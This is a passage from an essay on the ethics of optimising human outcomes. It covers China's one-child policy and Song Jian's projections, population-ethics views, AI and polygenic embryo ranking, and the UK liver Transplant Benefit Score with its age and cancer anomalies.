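| 1.5 | Peaks at 1.17 billion in 2027 |
| 1 | Peaks at 1.05 billion in 2004, then falls to 370 million by 2080 |

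*The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) reports that Song and his colleagues projected a population of more than 3 billion in 2050 at three births per woman. They thought the ideal was 650 to 700 million people within about a century. They wanted every couple to be limited to one child by 1985 and for the next 20 to 40 years. The limit had to be temporary because the last row of the table ends far below their ideal.

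### What the mathematics took for granted

The group derived its ideal population not from the equation but from estimates of resources such as food and fresh water, which depend on how well people ought to live and how far technology will improve. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) calls the claims pseudo-scientific and traces them to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, which warned that the world would reach the earth's limits within a century.

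The answer also depends on the time horizon. Fewer births mean fewer children to feed and teach over twenty years, while the workforce is still growing, but a shrinking workforce and many pensioners over sixty. The experts behind the projections thought ageing wouldn't be a worry for several decades, because people aged 65 and over would make up only 8.9% of the population by 2000. They were right about those decades, but the share has since passed 15% and is still rising. A long horizon can also mislead. The most alarming projection kept fertility at three births per woman for a hundred years, although the actual rate had already fallen below three by the time the newspaper printed the projection.

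The third assumption was that couples would obey, since $\beta$ in the equation is whatever the planner chooses. The Monitor's correspondent had friends who were expecting their first baby and planned to stop there if it was a boy, but the father was reluctant to say what they would do if it was a girl. Marketplace (2010) reports that a Chinese critic, Liang Zhongtang, argued in key meetings that many rural families found having only one child unthinkable, but Song won. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who studied the episode, told Marketplace that Song "treated people like missiles". Unlike missiles, couples can resist control, and a couple may want a son enough to hide a pregnancy.

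### How far Song's numbers mattered

In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh calls Song the scientific architect of the strict policy. She says the resources and self-confidence of defence science helped him convince China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. He also had few rivals. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UC Irvine, 2010) explains that Mao had more or less demolished demography and sociology, while most defence scientists had been able to keep working. *Song Jian* (2011), from the state-run China Daily, credits him with helping the leadership formulate the policy.

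Whyte and colleagues put more weight on politics. China's leaders began considering a one-child limit in 1978, before the projections appeared, because they wanted income per head to grow faster. Olsder also thinks China would have adopted the policy without him, perhaps later or in a slightly different form. These accounts are compatible if the leaders had already decided to cut births and the projections helped them choose one child over two.

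Their own population target didn't require them to choose one child over two. An open letter announcing the policy set a goal of fewer than 1.2 billion people at the end of the century, according to Dialogue Earth's *Time to drop the one-child policy*. Liang had proposed two children per couple, with late marriage and a long gap between births. Goodkind cites a 1985 study by Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts which found that Liang's plan could have met the target. China actually had about 1.25 billion people in 2000.

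### Coercion and the births averted

Compulsion began before the one-child policy. From the early 1970s, a campaign called "later, longer, fewer" required late marriage, at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local birth planning workers recorded women's contraception and menstrual cycles, and harassed women with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions. Fertility fell from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

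The one-child policy was harsher. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. Yet fertility fluctuated through most of the 1980s with no lasting decline. From 1984 most rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl. By 1989 government leaders and state media admitted that the policy had largely failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing Calls for New Birth Control Efforts*. The government then held local officials responsible for births. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the birth target could lose promotion or even his post, however well he performed otherwise. Goodkind points out that heavy fines also gave parents and officials a reason to conceal children, so the target made the data planners needed less reliable.

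Chinese officials claim that birth limits prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues trace the claim to a government study that drew a straight line through birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and estimated that 338 million fewer births had occurred than projected. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which attributed the entire reduction to the one-child policy. Whyte and colleagues call the result "entirely bogus". In 16 countries that had birth rates like China's in 1970 and no compulsory programme, they found that birth rates had fallen much faster than the study's projection. They also calculate that at least 70% of the fall in China's fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy.

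Goodkind used the same 16 countries to estimate the number the critics hadn't supplied. If China's fertility had followed the path of those countries, he estimates, it would have had 520 million more people by 2015, and the one-child era accounts for about 400 million of them. Using Vietnam instead, which had a milder two-child policy, he gets 360 million for the whole programme. He thinks the steep fall in fertility in the 1970s makes the later policy look weaker than it was. At least a third of that fall came from making people marry later, and in 1980 the government let them marry younger again, which pushed births up just as the new limit was pushing them down. The effect on population also grows with time, because the births prevented include girls who would have had children of their own.

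Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, replied that Goodkind's figure of 400 million requires that, without the policy, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 births per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980, which they call absurd. They add that fertility took a very similar path in Thailand, which didn't use compulsion. Goodkind compared the one-child limit with no limit, but the realistic alternative was a looser limit. *Science* (2017) reported calls for the journal to withdraw his paper.

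The reply seriously weakens the figure for the one-child era. It weakens his estimate for the whole programme since 1970 less, because Whyte and colleagues themselves say that coercion played the dominant part in the fall in fertility before 1980. Neither side disputes that officials forced women to have abortions, and the case against doing so doesn't depend on how many births it prevented.

### Missing girls, and a change of target

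Song's equation takes the share of females, $k(r)$, as given, but the policy helped to change it. Parents who wanted a son and could have only one or two children had a reason to abort female fetuses, give up daughters for adoption or hide them from the registrar. By the mid-2000s China was recording about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of around 105. Olsder correctly replies that Chinese parents preferred boys long before the policy. South Korea also had a similar imbalance around 1990 without a legal limit on births. But couples limited to one child could not keep a daughter and try again for a son, whereas couples allowed four could usually have a son that way.

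China now wants more births. It allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. In 2025 it introduced a national subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year (about $500) for each child under three, and in January 2026 it began charging value added tax on contraceptives. The control problem is the same, but the goal is now to raise births instead of lowering them, a reversal Olsder and Strijbos said was possible.

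Couples haven't responded as the planners hoped. Project Syndicate's *Two Cheers for Population Decline* reports that births rose to 17.86 million in 2016, when China's one-child policy ended, but fell to 15.23 million by 2018. In 2025 there were about 7.9 million. In Cato Unbound's *Pro-Natalism's Checkered Past* (2011), the historian Matthew Connelly says that most people who study incentives to have children find very little effect, and that nobody has a theory that can predict why childbearing changes. If he is right, a planner doesn't know how her policies affect $\beta$, and better computers won't help much until she does. China showed that a planner can still prevent births by force, but that is a poor reason to try to control them.

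### Why no target is neutral

A planner who could control births perfectly would still have to decide which population to aim for. Suppose a country has 10 million people and three possible plans. Each life gets a score for well-being, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Plan | Existing people | New children | Total (millions of points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
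| A | 10 million at 80 | 2 million at 80 | 960 | 80 |
| B | 10 million at 75 | 8 million at 60 | 1,230 | 68 |
| C | 10 million at 82 | 2 million at 50 | 920 | 77 |

On the total view, the best population is the one with the most total well-being, so the planner should choose B. On the average view, she should choose A, where average well-being is highest. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. One simple version counts only the people who will exist whatever she does, so she should choose C. Those people do best under C, perhaps because they borrow money that the children will have to repay.

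Leaving future children out of the objective function, even in an attempt to stay neutral, gives their lives a weight of zero, so the optimiser would choose C.

Plan C raises the non-identity problem. It looks unfair to the two million children, who get 50 when children under plan A get 80, but it hasn't made any of them worse off if their lives are worth living and they would otherwise never have existed. The two plans probably produce different children, because a policy can change who is born, as the advice to delay pregnancy did during the Zika epidemic. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways or motor cars.

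Parfit concluded that something can be wrong with C even though it is worse for nobody. He thought that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who do live have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have lived. That seems right for A and C, which have equal numbers of children, but it doesn't help compare A and B, because their numbers differ.

Each view also has consequences that its supporters would rather avoid. On the total view, a trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, are better than ten billion people at 80, because their points add up to 1,000 billion rather than 800 billion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids it, but on that view, if a million people are in torment at −100, creating another million at −90 is an improvement because it raises the average to −95. The simple person-affecting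 view gives no reason against creating miserable people, since they wouldn't otherwise have existed. Its defenders usually add that we have a reason not to create a bad life but no reason to create a good one, and then have to explain the asymmetry.

A planner could count only the well-being above some critical level, such as 20. A life at 1 then scores −19, so the trillion people are no longer the better outcome. But someone at 10, who is glad to be alive, now counts as a loss of 10 points, and the planner would rank enough people like her as worse than one person in torment. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy every condition on a short list that nearly everyone finds plausible. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists said that a theory which implies the repugnant conclusion may still be acceptable. A designer who picks a theory is taking a side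 in this dispute, even if one of them is correct.

Even if China's policy did prevent 400 million births, whether that was a loss depends on which view one takes. On the total view, it was an enormous loss if those people would have had good lives, unless everyone else gained as much. On the simple person-affecting view, their absence is no loss in itself, and what matters is the effect on people who lived, including the women whom officials sterilised. Whyte and colleagues mention that *The Economist* ranked the policy in 2014 as the fourth most effective action against greenhouse gas emissions, a ranking based on tonnes of carbon that leaves out both the people never born and the women sterilised.

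Even a planner with the correct theory would lack the authority to apply it to couples, because having children is the kind of decision that Raz's independence condition protects.

### The best child

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to transfer first. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that they should choose the embryo expected to have the best life, or at least as good a life as any of the others, based on the available information. He called this principle procreative beneficence. In his simplest case, a couple has two embryos that are alike except that one has a predisposition to asthma, and he thinks they have good reason to choose the other.

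This can't be for the sake of the child with asthma, who would never exist if the parents followed Savulescu's advice. The principle depends on an impersonal comparison like Parfit's between A and C. It is also meant for parents, and Savulescu thinks other people may try to persuade a couple who choose differently but shouldn't coerce them. He accepts that other reasons can outweigh the principle.

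Disability scholars object that a diagnosis is a poor guide to how well somebody's life will go. Adrienne Asch argued that selecting against a disability lets one trait stand for a whole person, and that much of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people. In 2002 a deaf couple in the United States drew wide attention for having sought a deaf sperm donor. They saw deafness as a culture and believed they could be good parents to a deaf child. Savulescu would reply that he is ranking prospects, not the worth of people, and that a deaf child will probably have fewer options. But it is hard to say how much deafness itself limits those options and how much they are limited by schools and employers that don't use sign language.

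The point about society also applies to choosing a child's sex. Where people treat daughters badly, a son can expect an easier life, so the principle on its own seems to require every couple to choose a boy. If they all did, the sons would struggle to find wives. Savulescu can say that the public interest outweighs the principle here, but each couple chooses only among its own embryos and has little effect on the overall sex ratio.

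To follow the principle, parents also have to know which life would be best. The bioethicist Michael Parker doubts that anyone could rank possible lives, since good lives differ in kind and some of what makes them good comes from overcoming difficulties. The principle is most plausible when used to avoid an early, painful and fatal disease, which is bad on any reasonable theory of well-being. It gives much less guidance on whether to prefer a calm child to an ambitious one.

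### Software that ranks embryos

Clinics can already use AI to choose embryos. A typical system analyses time-lapse images and predicts which embryo is most likely to produce a pregnancy. The prediction doesn't measure how well the child would live, so a couple who follow it aren't necessarily practising procreative beneficence.

In 2021 Afnan and colleagues, who included Savulescu and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argued that clinics should rank embryos only with interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow. Doctors can't easily tell whether an opaque model has learned about embryos or about the cameras and patients at the clinic that supplied its data, and parents can't tell whether its ranking reflects anything they care about. If male embryos developed slightly faster and the model favoured fast development, it would select more boys without anyone having asked for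 them. A single couple would never notice, but the effect could be large if thousands of clinics used the same model.

They also called for randomised trials. Illingworth and colleagues published one in 2024, with 1,066 patients at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. A deep-learning system chose the embryo for half of the patients, and embryologists chose for the rest using standard visual grading. Pregnancy rates were 46.5% with the software and 48.2% without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial couldn't rule out that the software's rate was more than five percentage points lower, which was the limit the researchers had set. The software was about ten times faster. Saving staff time is a reasonable argument for using it, but only weakly justifies accepting a ranking that nobody can explain.

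### Polygenic screening

Other companies rank embryos by their DNA. Most common diseases and traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and a polygenic score adds up these effects. In 2025 two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began selling embryo rankings that cover predicted intelligence as well as disease. Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby".

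How much parents could gain depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score. Under simple assumptions, the best-scoring of $n$ embryos should exceed the average of the batch by

$$G = i_n\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the trait in the population, $r^2$ is the share of its variation that the score explains, and $i_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. The 2 is there because siblings vary genetically only about half as much as strangers. With five embryos ($i_5 \approx 1.16$), a standard deviation of 15 IQ points and a score that explains 5% of the variation, the gain is about 2.8 points. Karavani and colleagues estimated about 2.5 in 2019. Herasight claims more for its newer scores, but doubling the gain from the same embryos requires a score that explains four times as much.

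For disease, the benefit of choosing among embryos sounds larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Lencz and colleagues estimated in 2021 that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk score out of five could roughly halve the risk of schizophrenia. Halving a 1% risk brings it to 0.5%, so about 200 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case. The absolute benefit could be larger for a couple with a strong family history.

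Both estimates assume the parents have five embryos that could become children. Many IVF patients have fewer, and the top-ranked one may not implant. The scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry isn't European, because most participants in the underlying studies had European ancestors. Selecting for one trait can also select for others. For instance, variants associated with more years of education are also associated with a higher risk of bipolar disorder.

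Researchers can test whether the scores predict differences within families by comparing adult siblings. They can't yet know how selected children will fare with diseases that begin in adulthood, because the first children born after polygenic screening are still at primary school. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that clinics shouldn't yet offer the screening. A couple who understand these limits may still prefer a slightly lower risk to a random choice, which isn't irrational, since they have to transfer one embryo first anyway.

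### Parents and planners

Parents who pick an embryo and a planner who sets a birth quota both treat reproduction as something to improve, but only the parents are deciding about their own family, and they can refuse to rank embryos at all. If some parents choose badly, others will choose differently, whereas a planner's mistake affects everyone at once, as happened with China's birth quotas.

The distinction gets weaker when parents use somebody else's ranking. In 2022 Widen and colleagues published an index that combines genetic risk scores for 20 diseases, weighting each by its estimated effect on life expectancy. Parents can use it to compare embryos by a single number, but its designers have already chosen how much a risk of diabetes matters compared with a risk of schizophrenia. If most clinics adopted one such index as the default, its designers would influence a generation without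 any authority over it. A clinic could reduce this influence by showing each risk separately, with its uncertainty, and letting parents choose the weights or ignore them.

Financial pressure can also shift reproductive choices from parents to planners. An insurer that charged more to cover a child whose parents had declined screening would be penalizing them for refusing, much as Chinese officials fined couples for having a second child.

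## Whose deaths an algorithm prevents first

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults in the UK were on the active waiting list for a liver, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). They all exist already, so whoever allocates the livers can ignore the puzzles about people who might never be born. Nearly everyone also agrees that the aim is to reduce mortality. But donors are scarce, and this aim doesn't determine who should get the next liver.

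Preventing a death only postpones it. A surgeon who saves a man of 65 may give him fifteen more years. An allocator could therefore try to postpone as many deaths as possible, add as many years of life as possible, or give everyone a fair span of life.

Suppose a hospital can save only one of three people: a newborn, a woman of 30 or a man of 65. Whoever it saves will live to 80. If it counts deaths, it has no reason to prefer any of them, since two people will die whatever it does. If it counts life-years, it should save the newborn, who gains 80, ahead of the woman, who gains 50, and the man, who gains 15. If it wants everyone to have a fair span of life, it should again save the newborn, who has lived the least.

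The last two aims conflict when the older person stands to gain as much as the younger one. If a drug would give the woman and the man ten more years each, they tie on life-years, but without it she would die at 30 and he would die at 65. Preventing the most deaths can also conflict with saving the most years. A ministry that could save either ten people aged 65 or four people aged 30 would save more lives by choosing the older group, but more years of life (200 against 150) by choosing the younger group.

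### What somebody loses by dying

Counting life-years has a philosophical theory behind it, the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would have had if they had gone on living. Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us, because while we exist we aren't dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist to suffer it. Thomas Nagel replied in "Death" (1970) that something can be bad for a person who never feels it. He described an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him in the state of a contented baby. The man doesn't mind, but he has suffered a great misfortune because of the life he could have had. Nagel thought death was bad for the same reason.

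On this account, how bad a death is depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a man dies in a car crash a week before an undetected aneurysm would have killed him, he loses only a week. If all years are equally good, the newborn loses most and the man of 65 loses least, the same order as counting life-years gives. Nagel saw that the account implies no natural age at which death stops being a loss. Tolstoy, who died at 82, lost whatever further years he could have enjoyed, as Keats did at 25, though we think of only Keats's death as tragic.

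Many people doubt that a newborn loses more by dying than a woman of 30 with friends, plans and perhaps children. The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains this doubt in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He imagines that you are 20 and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would let you live another 60 years, but it would wipe out your memory and radically change your personality. If all that mattered was the amount of good life ahead, you should accept it without hesitation. Most of us would hesitate, because the person who enjoyed those 60 years would have so little connection to who we are now.

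McMahan concludes that the strength of somebody's present interest in her future, which he calls a time-relative interest, depends on how much good that future contains and how closely memory, intentions and character connect her to the person who will live it. A newborn has a long future but almost no such connection to it. McMahan gives no scale, but suppose the connection is 0.1 for the newborn and 0.9 for each adult. Multiplying by the years at stake gives 8 for the newborn, 45 for the woman and 13.5 for the man, so the woman comes first and the newborn last. With a connection of 0.2, the newborn would score 16 and move ahead of the man. Nobody knows how to measure this connection, so an optimiser's ranking of the youngest patients would rest on a guess.

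McMahan acknowledges that his view has disturbing implications for how wrong it is to kill an infant. It also invites the reply that a child whom a hospital saves at two days old will, at 30, be as attached to her life as anyone else. This reply seems strong if a planner should consider whole lives, but weaker if a patient's claim depends on her interests at the time of the choice.

### A fair innings

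The idea of a fair innings is that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life. John Harris discussed a simple version in 1985, in which everyone below a threshold age, such as 70, has an equal claim and takes priority over people who have passed it. With a threshold of 70, the newborn, the woman and the man would all have an equal chance. If the threshold were 60, the newborn and the woman would have priority over the man.

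The health economist Alan Williams developed a more gradual version in 1997, when he was nearly 70. He thought that people who die well short of a normal span have been cheated and that those who outlive it are on borrowed time. He measured the span in lifetime QALYs and proposed giving more weight to health gains for people who would otherwise fall short. This puts the newborn first, then the woman, then the man. It also partly answers Harris's complaint, because someone who has lived with a serious disability has had fewer QALYs so far and therefore gets extra weight.

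The geriatrician John Grimley Evans argued against Alan Williams in the *British Medical Journal* that the value of a life is for the person living it to judge, and that the state shouldn't treat citizens as worth less because they belong to an older group. Williams could answer that age differs from race or sex, since people who live long enough are young first and old later. But his principle also seems to favour men, because women tend to live longer, and in 2005 he and Aki Tsuchiya wrote a paper asking whether men were getting an unfair deal. He also hoped to narrow the gap between social classes, which more people would welcome.

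The table sets out how the views treat the three patients.

| View | Newborn | Woman of 30 | Man of 65 | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 1 death | 1 death | 1 death | Nobody |
| Most life-years, or simple deprivation | 80 years to lose | 50 | 15 | Newborn |
| Time-relative interests (invented weights) | 8 | 45 | 13.5 | Woman |
| Fair innings, Alan Williams's version | 0 years so far | 30 | 65 | Newborn |

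None of them puts the man first. The DALY's old age weights favoured young adults too, though because other people depend on them.

### Whether a longer life is always better

All of this assumes that more life is good for the person who gets it. The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned that in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay about a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at age 42 for three centuries. She has become cold and bored, and finally refuses another dose.

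Bernard Williams thought that dying is bad for anyone who still has what he called categorical desires. These give us a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires, such as the wish for a warm bed tonight, matter only if we are going to be alive. But he thought nobody's categorical desires could last for ever. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could interest a woman of that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character keeps changing, it is unclear why she should care now about the distant person she would become.

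John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures exhaust themselves. Somebody who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never want to climb it again, but people enjoy music, good meals and old friends for decades, especially if they leave some time in between. He seems right about this, and Elina's misery may owe a lot to her having outlived everyone she loved. In any case, her problem arises after 300 years, so it gives a hospital no reason to think that a man of 65 would be bored at 80.

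The idea of categorical desires matters more for people who are ill now. In April 2025, seven patient groups published a joint statement on liver allocation, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which includes accounts from people who had waited for transplants. One person, who received a liver at 27, had planned how to end their life if things got worse. Another described an itch so constant that sleep was nearly impossible. A measure that counts only days alive counts these days the same as days in good health.

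### How the UK scores patients for livers

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that until March 2018 the UK offered each liver to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors chose a patient according to estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, had set up a working group in 2013 to find a better method. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that the group had to pursue aims that included the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it, two aims that can conflict.

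The British Liver Trust describes the three main options the group had. Ranking by need gives the liver to whoever would die soonest without it. Ranking by utility gives it to whoever would live longest with it, which tends to favour patients who are less ill. Ranking by benefit gives it to the person whose life it would extend most. In 2014 the group recommended benefit, which combines the other two. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the change should add life-years and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

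Measuring benefit amounts to applying the deprivation account to each patient, by asking how much life she would lose if this liver went to somebody else. When a suitable liver becomes available, a computer takes 28 facts about the donor and each patient. One statistical model predicts the patient's survival on the waiting list, and another predicts her survival with this particular liver. The difference is her Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). If $S_1(t)$ is her predicted chance of being alive after $t$ days with the liver and $S_0(t)$ her chance without it, then

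$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^{1826} S_1(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^{1826} S_0(t)\,dt$$

The patient with the highest score is offered the liver first, and if she or her doctors decline, the offer passes to the next patient. A patient who would certainly die today without the liver and certainly live for five years with it would score 1,826, the number of days in five years. This is the maximum, because the score doesn't count any life after the fifth year.

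### Why younger patients score lower

A score meant to reward extra years of life ought to help the young. Attia and colleagues tested this in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024). They took the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease at the Edinburgh transplant unit, combined them with synthetic data, and calculated what the score would predict at different ages. These were the medians:

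| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with one | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores aren't exactly the differences between the rows above them, because the median of a set of differences needn't equal the difference between two medians.)

The older group scored nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference came from survival without a transplant, where the groups differed by 598 days. With a transplant, they differed by only 26. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the five-year limit explains this. About 85% of patients are alive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone gets a figure of around four and a half years. The score therefore barely distinguishes a patient who would live another ten years from one who would live another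 forty. In practice it mostly measures need, although predicting survival after the operation was supposed to be its advantage over the old system.

The score is also an odd measure of need. Both age groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, the UK's standard index of liver disease severity, and they did not differ on the indices used in other countries either. The score is based on the assumption that an older patient will die much sooner than a younger one with the same disease. That may be partly true, but Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. They found that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list, whereas many younger ones had to be dangerously ill to score that high. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the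 *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The study suggests that this was a slight overstatement.

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the limit. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone knows exactly how long each patient will live.

| | Lives without the liver | Lives with it | Gain within 5 years | Gain within 30 years |
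|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 30 | 3 years | 35 years | 2 years | 27 years |
| Man of 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 4 years | 11 years |

The man gains twice as much as the woman over five years, but she gains more than twice as much as he does over thirty. Their gains are equal at 14 years, at 11 each, and any longer horizon favours her, even though nothing about either patient has changed.

A patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that a younger patient who dies loses more expected years of life, and that years of waiting can damage a young adult's career and chances of having a family. The developers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones, Narayanan and colleagues report. Narayanan and colleagues found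 no explanation of why the 2022 revision of the score kept the limit, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect of age was.

Survival over thirty years was hard for the developers to predict. They would need records of people who had transplants thirty years ago, when surgery and drugs were worse. A model could extrapolate from shorter records, but its errors would grow the further ahead it predicted. This justifies some caution about long predictions, but not a value of zero for the sixth year, which is also an estimate and almost certainly a bad one.

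### When cancer seemed to prolong life

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew attention to another fault in the first version of the score. Changing only a waiting-list patient's diagnosis, from no cancer to cancer, raised the model's prediction of how long she would live without a transplant. This made her need seem smaller and lowered her score. For the first three years of the scheme, patients with liver cancer rarely got a liver through it.

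The developers had used separate sets of models, each with its own data, for patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could then be reasonable for its own group, while comparing the two gave absurd results. Researchers could not see this from the coefficients and found it only by running invented patients through both models. A reader of Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a defence by Raj and colleagues, that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This might justify a lower score in some cases, but it is hardly evidence that cancer helps patients survive.

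NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022. In May 2023 it also removed hospital inpatient status from the models for patients without cancer, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Inpatient status was statistically significant, but the committees that oversee the scheme decided it shouldn't count. People were therefore already overriding statistical results when they saw a reason to, which makes it harder to argue that they had no control over the five-year limit.

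### The defence of the score

The scheme's defenders can say that it reduced the number of patients who died waiting, which is what many patients would want most. Attia and colleagues, its main critics, accept that fewer patients died soon after joining the list. They also say that death rates became equal across the age range as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. If older patients died more often under the old system, some of what looks like bias in the new one is a correction.

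The official figures are less clear than this suggests. Among adults who joined the list in the three years to March 2017, 10 to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Under the new scheme, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12%, depending on the year. It is hard to say how much the score itself achieved, because the pandemic disrupted transplants in the middle of the period and the scheme also began sharing livers nationally when it introduced the score. One-year survival after a transplant didn't change significantly, so there is no sign that the scheme was wasting livers on people too ill to benefit.

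Need is also a reasonable basis for allocation. Most national schemes use it, according to the British Liver Trust, and doctors can predict who will die without a transplant better than they can predict who will live longest after one. Allocating by need makes particular sense when more livers are expected. In the hypothetical case, the man will die within a year without a transplant, but the woman can wait three years. Both will live if the hospital gives him the first liver and she gets another in time.

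That argument works only if her turn comes. By the time the next liver arrives, another man of 65 with a year to live may have joined the list, and he will outrank her. Her priority won't match his until she also has only a year left. Some patients become too ill to survive the operation while they wait, and doctors then have to take them off the list. If a scheme relies on younger patients being able to wait, its designers should make sure those patients eventually get a liver, perhaps by giving some credit for time on the list. The UK scheme gives most patients none, because research found that waiting time didn't help with need, utility or benefit.

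If the aim is the fewest deaths, a scheme under which 8% of younger patients and 8% of older patients die treats the two groups equally. But on the fair innings view, the scheme is unfair to the young, because someone who dies at 30 has had less than half the life of someone who dies at 65.

### What the score leaves to other rules

The score affects fewer transplants than its critics sometimes suggest. The policy that took effect in October 2025 applies it only to livers from brain-dead donors. Before the score is used, those livers go to more urgent cases: first patients whose own liver has suddenly failed, then people with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer), then anyone who also needs an intestine, heart or lung. Livers from donors who died because their heart stopped go to the local transplant centre, where doctors still choose the patient.

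Between March 2018 and September 2025, UK hospitals carried out 6,623 liver transplants from dead donors. The score directly determined who received about 2,400 of the livers, roughly a third.

Some people need a transplant for a condition that makes life miserable but doesn't usually kill quickly, such as an untreatable itch. A score that counts days of survival would nearly always rank them last, so the software randomly assigns about one in ten of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list to this group, and ranks its members by how long they have waited. The designers evidently knew that deaths and life-years weren't all that mattered, but they accounted for the rest outside the score.

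### The review of 2025

NHS Blood and Transplant formally reviewed the scheme and asked patients for their views in a survey that British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) announced that March. The seven patient groups wanted more attention to years of life beyond the five-year limit, and they asked for quality of life to count. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response by a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, sets out what the review committee recommended in its draft of September 2025:

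- a score that ranks patients by need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond the usual severity index
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- extra points for patients whose diagnosis puts them at a disadvantage
- an appeals process
- a public tool for calculating scores

The draft would therefore change the objective as well as the formula. It would score patients on need, without age, rather than lengthen the horizon as the patient groups had suggested in April. The woman and the man in the invented case would then rank equally if they were equally ill, whereas a thirty-year horizon would put the woman well ahead. Removing younger patients' disadvantage without favouring them is probably easier to defend to the public than a rule that openly prefers them. But the score would no longer count the years a transplant adds, and someone who takes the deprivation account seriously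 will think it leaves out most of what a young patient stands to lose.

Accounting for quality of life could make a large difference. If a patient has the median figures for the younger group and her days of waiting are only half as good as healthy ones, her benefit rises from $1573 - 861 = 712$ to $1573 - 0.5 \times 861 \approx 1143$. The committee accepted that nobody has a validated tool for measuring quality of life in this setting. Using it could also bring back the double jeopardy that Harris described. Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old at the centre of the *Financial Times* investigation, has cystic fibrosis as well as liver disease. Weighting for her health after the transplant could count against her, although weighting for the misery of waiting would help her. The committee could avoid this problem by weighting only the time before the operation.

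The appeals process and the calculator address some of her complaints. She learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She eventually worked out how it applied to her by using a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team.

NHS Blood and Transplant has been slow to act on earlier proposals. PSC Support complains that some agreed changes had waited more than five years. In November 2025, statisticians were still examining what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. The policy in force from October 2025 continued to define benefit as the difference between survival with and without a transplant.

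Rules for other organs can change faster. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the same body gave children much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors. Children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and had waited five times as long. Supporters of the fair innings argument would welcome the change, although doctors and families seem to have pressed for it mainly because of the waiting times.

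### Choosing what to predict

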